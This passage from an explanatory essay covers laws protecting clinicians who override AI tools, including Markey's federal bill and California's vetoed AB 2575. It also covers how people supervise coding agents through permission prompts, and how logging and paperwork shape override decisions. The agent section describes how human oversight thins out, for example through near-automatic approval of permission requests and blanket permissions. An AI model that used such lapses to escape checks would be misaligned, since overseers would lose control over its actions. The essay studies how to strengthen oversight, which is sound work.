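The bill's protections would extend beyond hospitals to people whom health plans employ to make coverage decisions. If a case manager like those at naviHealth got a bad review for exceeding the software's projected days, she could plausibly argue that the company had punished her for overriding. The company might reply that the review concerned her overall results and not any particular override.

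An override would qualify for protection if the professional judged, at the time, that it was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Protection would therefore depend on what she thought, not on the outcome or on whether her view was reasonable. A doctor who closed an alert without reading it might not qualify, since he made no judgement about it, but one who read it and reached a foolish conclusion might well qualify, at least as long as he acted within his scope of practice.

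The Senate referred the bill to its health committee on the day Markey introduced it, and it has not become law. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, Markey will have to introduce it again.

### California passes a protection, and the governor vetoes it

California came closer to protecting overrides when Assemblymember Liz Ortega's bill, AB 2575, passed both houses of the state legislature in 2026. The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored it. Ortega argued that employers were pressuring health workers to defer to AI systems that could be opaque or wrong, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026).

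The version the committee proposed in April barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" her overriding or relying on clinical decision support. She still had to meet the standard of care and use her own judgement. She could complain of retaliation to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The bill also required employers to notify staff that they could override. That requirement remained in the version as amended two days after the committee's hearing (California State Assembly, *AB 2575*, 2026).

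Amber Lynch's case at naviHealth involved both missed targets and late paperwork. Because of the word "solely", an employer with similar reasons for dismissing a nurse could have argued that her overrides weren't the only cause.

Unlike the federal bill, AB 2575 protected people who followed the software as well as people who overrode it. The threshold formula shows why this difference matters. In an invented example, a nurse cares enough about the patient to give either mistake a weight of 10. Her employer's penalty adds 10 for a wrong acceptance and 20 for a wrong override, and the effort of filling in the override form counts as 1. In the example, each protection completely removes the penalty it covers.

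| What the law protects | Cost of a wrong acceptance (A) | Cost of a wrong override (B) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 30 | 0.62 |
| Overrides only | 20 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Overrides and reliance | 10 | 10 | 0.55 |

Protecting only overrides lowers the threshold below one half, so the nurse will override some outputs that she thinks are probably right. This makes sense if accepting a wrong output does more harm than overriding a right one, as with an all-clear on a brain scan, but not if the two mistakes are equally bad. If both overriding and accepting are protected, her decision depends mainly on her concern for the patient, plus the nuisance of filling in the form.

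AB 2575 would also have limited the ability of AI developers and deployers to blame the human user in lawsuits. Suppose a hospital's software fails to recognise a drug overdose, a nurse accepts its output and the patient dies. The software company might claim that the nurse's failure to override was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that ends the company's liability. The bill would have ruled out that defence for both the company that developed the tool and the hospital that deployed it, though they could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault. California law already prevents them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

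Hospitals, doctors' associations, health plans and technology companies opposed California's AB 2575. Their coalition argued in a letter to state senators, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), that the bill would give health workers "unrestrained authority" to override without review or supervision. They said a hospital could face liability if it responded to a mistaken override with discipline or peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's work. They also objected to paperwork about older software that the disclosure rules didn't fit.

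The concern about peer review was reasonable, because a hospital has to be able to act when a nurse repeatedly overrides good advice for bad reasons. But the April wording preserved the standard of care, which makes the claim of unrestrained authority hard to support. A hospital could have argued that it was disciplining the nurse for careless treatment, with or without software involved. That argument would have been difficult to judge, because an override and the treatment that follows it are often the same act, and someone would have had to decide which one the hospital was punishing.

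Supporters saw the bill as protection for people who catch the machine's mistakes. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* quotes Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, saying that nurses catch errors every day before they reach patients. She accused employers of wanting machines to overrule nurses and wanting nurses to "stay quiet about it". Her remarks are an argument for protecting good overrides, but they don't indicate how often fear of discipline prevents them.

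Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. His veto message didn't discuss the provision on lawsuits.

His objection would also apply to the federal bill, which sends retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor. A law could meet the objection and still offer protection by having clinicians decide whether an override was reasonable and leaving the labour official to decide whether the employer had retaliated.

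Newsom signed a related bill, AB 1979, the same day. According to Bihorac, it requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care, and it bars AI from doing work reserved for licensed professionals on its own. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) describes an early version that would have banned facilities from using AI to replace professional judgement. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the new law as letting doctors make the final call.

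After the veto, the nurses' union accused Newsom of giving hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The veto didn't give hospitals any new power, though, and AB 1979 may let nurses argue that a hospital that disciplines staff for reasonable overrides has not taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgement. No court seems to have tested that argument.

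Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they wanted. One new law prohibits employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. If software flagged a nurse for overriding too often, a person would have to review the case before she lost her job, but that person could still count her overrides against her.

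### People who supervise AI agents

Someone supervising an AI agent can face far more decisions than a nurse, who may see a few dozen alerts in a shift. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions. A coding agent, for example, might edit files, run tests and install software. The supervisor can approve each action in advance, interrupt the agent while it works or correct the result afterwards.

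*Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its requests for permission. The agent may rarely have proposed anything bad, or users may have stopped reading the requests. An earlier Anthropic report, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), says that confining the agent to a restricted part of the computer cut the number of requests by 84% in internal use.

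Experienced users supervise differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking permission for each action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

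Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. The figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so part of the gap may be because people who like working this way are more likely to keep using the tool. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions were justified.

A manager could easily misread a record of this work. An experienced developer who has switched off most permission requests will refuse very few, so a count of refusals will make her look passive, while a count of her interruptions will make her look unusually distrustful of the agent. Neither count shows that she has changed when she intervenes.

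Nothing seems to be known about how recording affects users' decisions to stop a coding agent. Coding agents commonly save their sessions, and Anthropic's figures come from records of real use, so there is no unrecorded group for comparison. Many users are also supervising work on their own projects, where no manager will ask why they stopped the agent.

The threshold formula suggests that even a small burden could matter in overseeing agents. Suppose a developer loses 1,000 units by approving a harmful action, which might delete a customer's data, and 1 unit by refusing a safe one. She should refuse whenever she thinks the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. If she must also write a reason for each refusal, at a loss of 1 more unit, the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. Nearly all the actions she sees may carry risks this small, so this requirement could lead her to approve many actions she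 would otherwise have refused.

Recording approvals might have a different effect from recording overrides. When an agent does damage, the log may show who approved the action, perhaps along with a thousand other actions that day. Fear of being named could make that person read more carefully. It could also lead her to give the agent blanket permission, so that her name is on one decision instead of a thousand. An employer who starts recording approvals should therefore check whether people have begun to avoid giving them.

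### Designing a record that deters less

Whatever the law requires, employers can make recording less of a deterrent to overriding. Each of the following choices makes it harder in some way to hold people responsible for bad decisions, and none has strong direct evidence behind it.

| Design | Main benefit | Cost to accountability | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record acceptances as fully as overrides | Missed overrides become visible too | More data about staff, and more to review | Good in theory, little tested |
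| Limit who can see names | Less fear of being judged | Careless individuals are harder to find | Some evidence that visibility changes behaviour |
| Keep learning apart from discipline | Staff can be candid about mistakes | Managers may be unable to use what reviewers learn | Long use in aviation, no measured effect on overrides |
| Make reasons optional, or ask later | Overriding takes less effort | Missing or less reliable explanations | Some evidence on effort, none on delay |
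| Protect reasonable overrides | A wrong override costs the person less | Someone has to judge what was reasonable | Good in theory, untested in law |

Recording acceptances as well as overrides has the clearest rationale, because most of the deterrent in the threshold model comes from recording only overrides. But as with data on unstable approaches in aviation, the extra records will make little difference unless managers act on them.

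Recording approvals and refusals equally can also be impractical if people have to explain their decisions. Suppose a developer handles 1,000 permission requests and refuses 70. At 15 seconds per explanation, explaining only the refusals takes about 18 minutes, while explaining every decision takes more than four hours. Her employer could log everything silently and ask for reasons on a random 20 approvals and 20 refusals, which would take ten minutes. She wouldn't know in advance which decisions she would have to explain, so refusing would no longer take more effort than approving at the moment she decides. Each refusal would still be more likely to be selected than each approval, because there are fewer refusals. Sampling the same percentage of each would fix that, but might turn up too few refusals to learn from.

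Almog's experiment and the small chest X-ray study give some support for limiting who can see the names in override records. But neither tested hiding names from managers in a real workplace, and the freelancers in Almog's experiment overrode the AI more when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

Removing names altogether can hide a serious problem with one person's overrides. In a hospital with 200 nurses who each make 50 overrides a year, reviewers might normally find 10 of each nurse's overrides unjustified. If one nurse makes 30 unjustified overrides, the hospital's overall rate rises only from 20% to 20.2%, which nobody will notice. If each nurse has a code number, her record stands out. A gatekeeper like those in American airlines could then match the code to a name and talk to her, while her manager sees only totals. Code numbers give less protection in small teams, because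 colleagues can often guess who made a particular decision.

Keeping learning separate from discipline protects people more than withholding their names does, because it limits how others can use the information even if they know the name. European aviation law does this for safety reports, though nobody has measured whether it makes pilots more willing to override automation. One drawback is that if a reviewer learns from a confidential interview that a nurse never reads the alerts, the hospital may have to find other evidence before it can act.

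Even if a hospital promises that an override log won't affect anyone's appraisal, it can't promise that a patient's lawyer will never see the log. Since 2005, American federal law has kept some of the analyses that hospitals make to improve safety out of most court cases, but it doesn't protect the patient's original medical record.

Requiring a written reason for an override probably helps most when the system is usually right, as in the antibiotic trial. A hospital might therefore require a reason for overriding a well-tested warning about a deadly drug combination, but make the reason optional for a new system whose errors it doesn't yet understand.

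When there is little time to act, people should be able to stop the system first and explain later. A developer who sees an agent deleting the wrong files shouldn't have to fill in a form before the stop button works. But she may still hesitate if she expects a long interview afterwards. By the time she explains, she may also have learned how things turned out, which may change how she remembers her reasons. A short note within the hour, before the result is known if possible, would be more reliable than an explanation at the end of the month. If giving a reason is optional, people are likely to skip it when they are busiest or least sure of their reasons.

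Protecting reasonable overrides addresses the consequences of being wrong, which mattered more than paperwork in most of the earlier examples. Its weakness, as Newsom pointed out, is that someone qualified has to decide what was reasonable. Clinicians from another department could judge this, using only what the nurse knew at the time and without being told what happened to the patient. They would disagree about some cases, as reviewers of drug alerts do. Nurses would also have to trust the panel before it could affect their behaviour, so the hospital would need to publish examples of overrides that the panel found reasonable even though they turned out badly.
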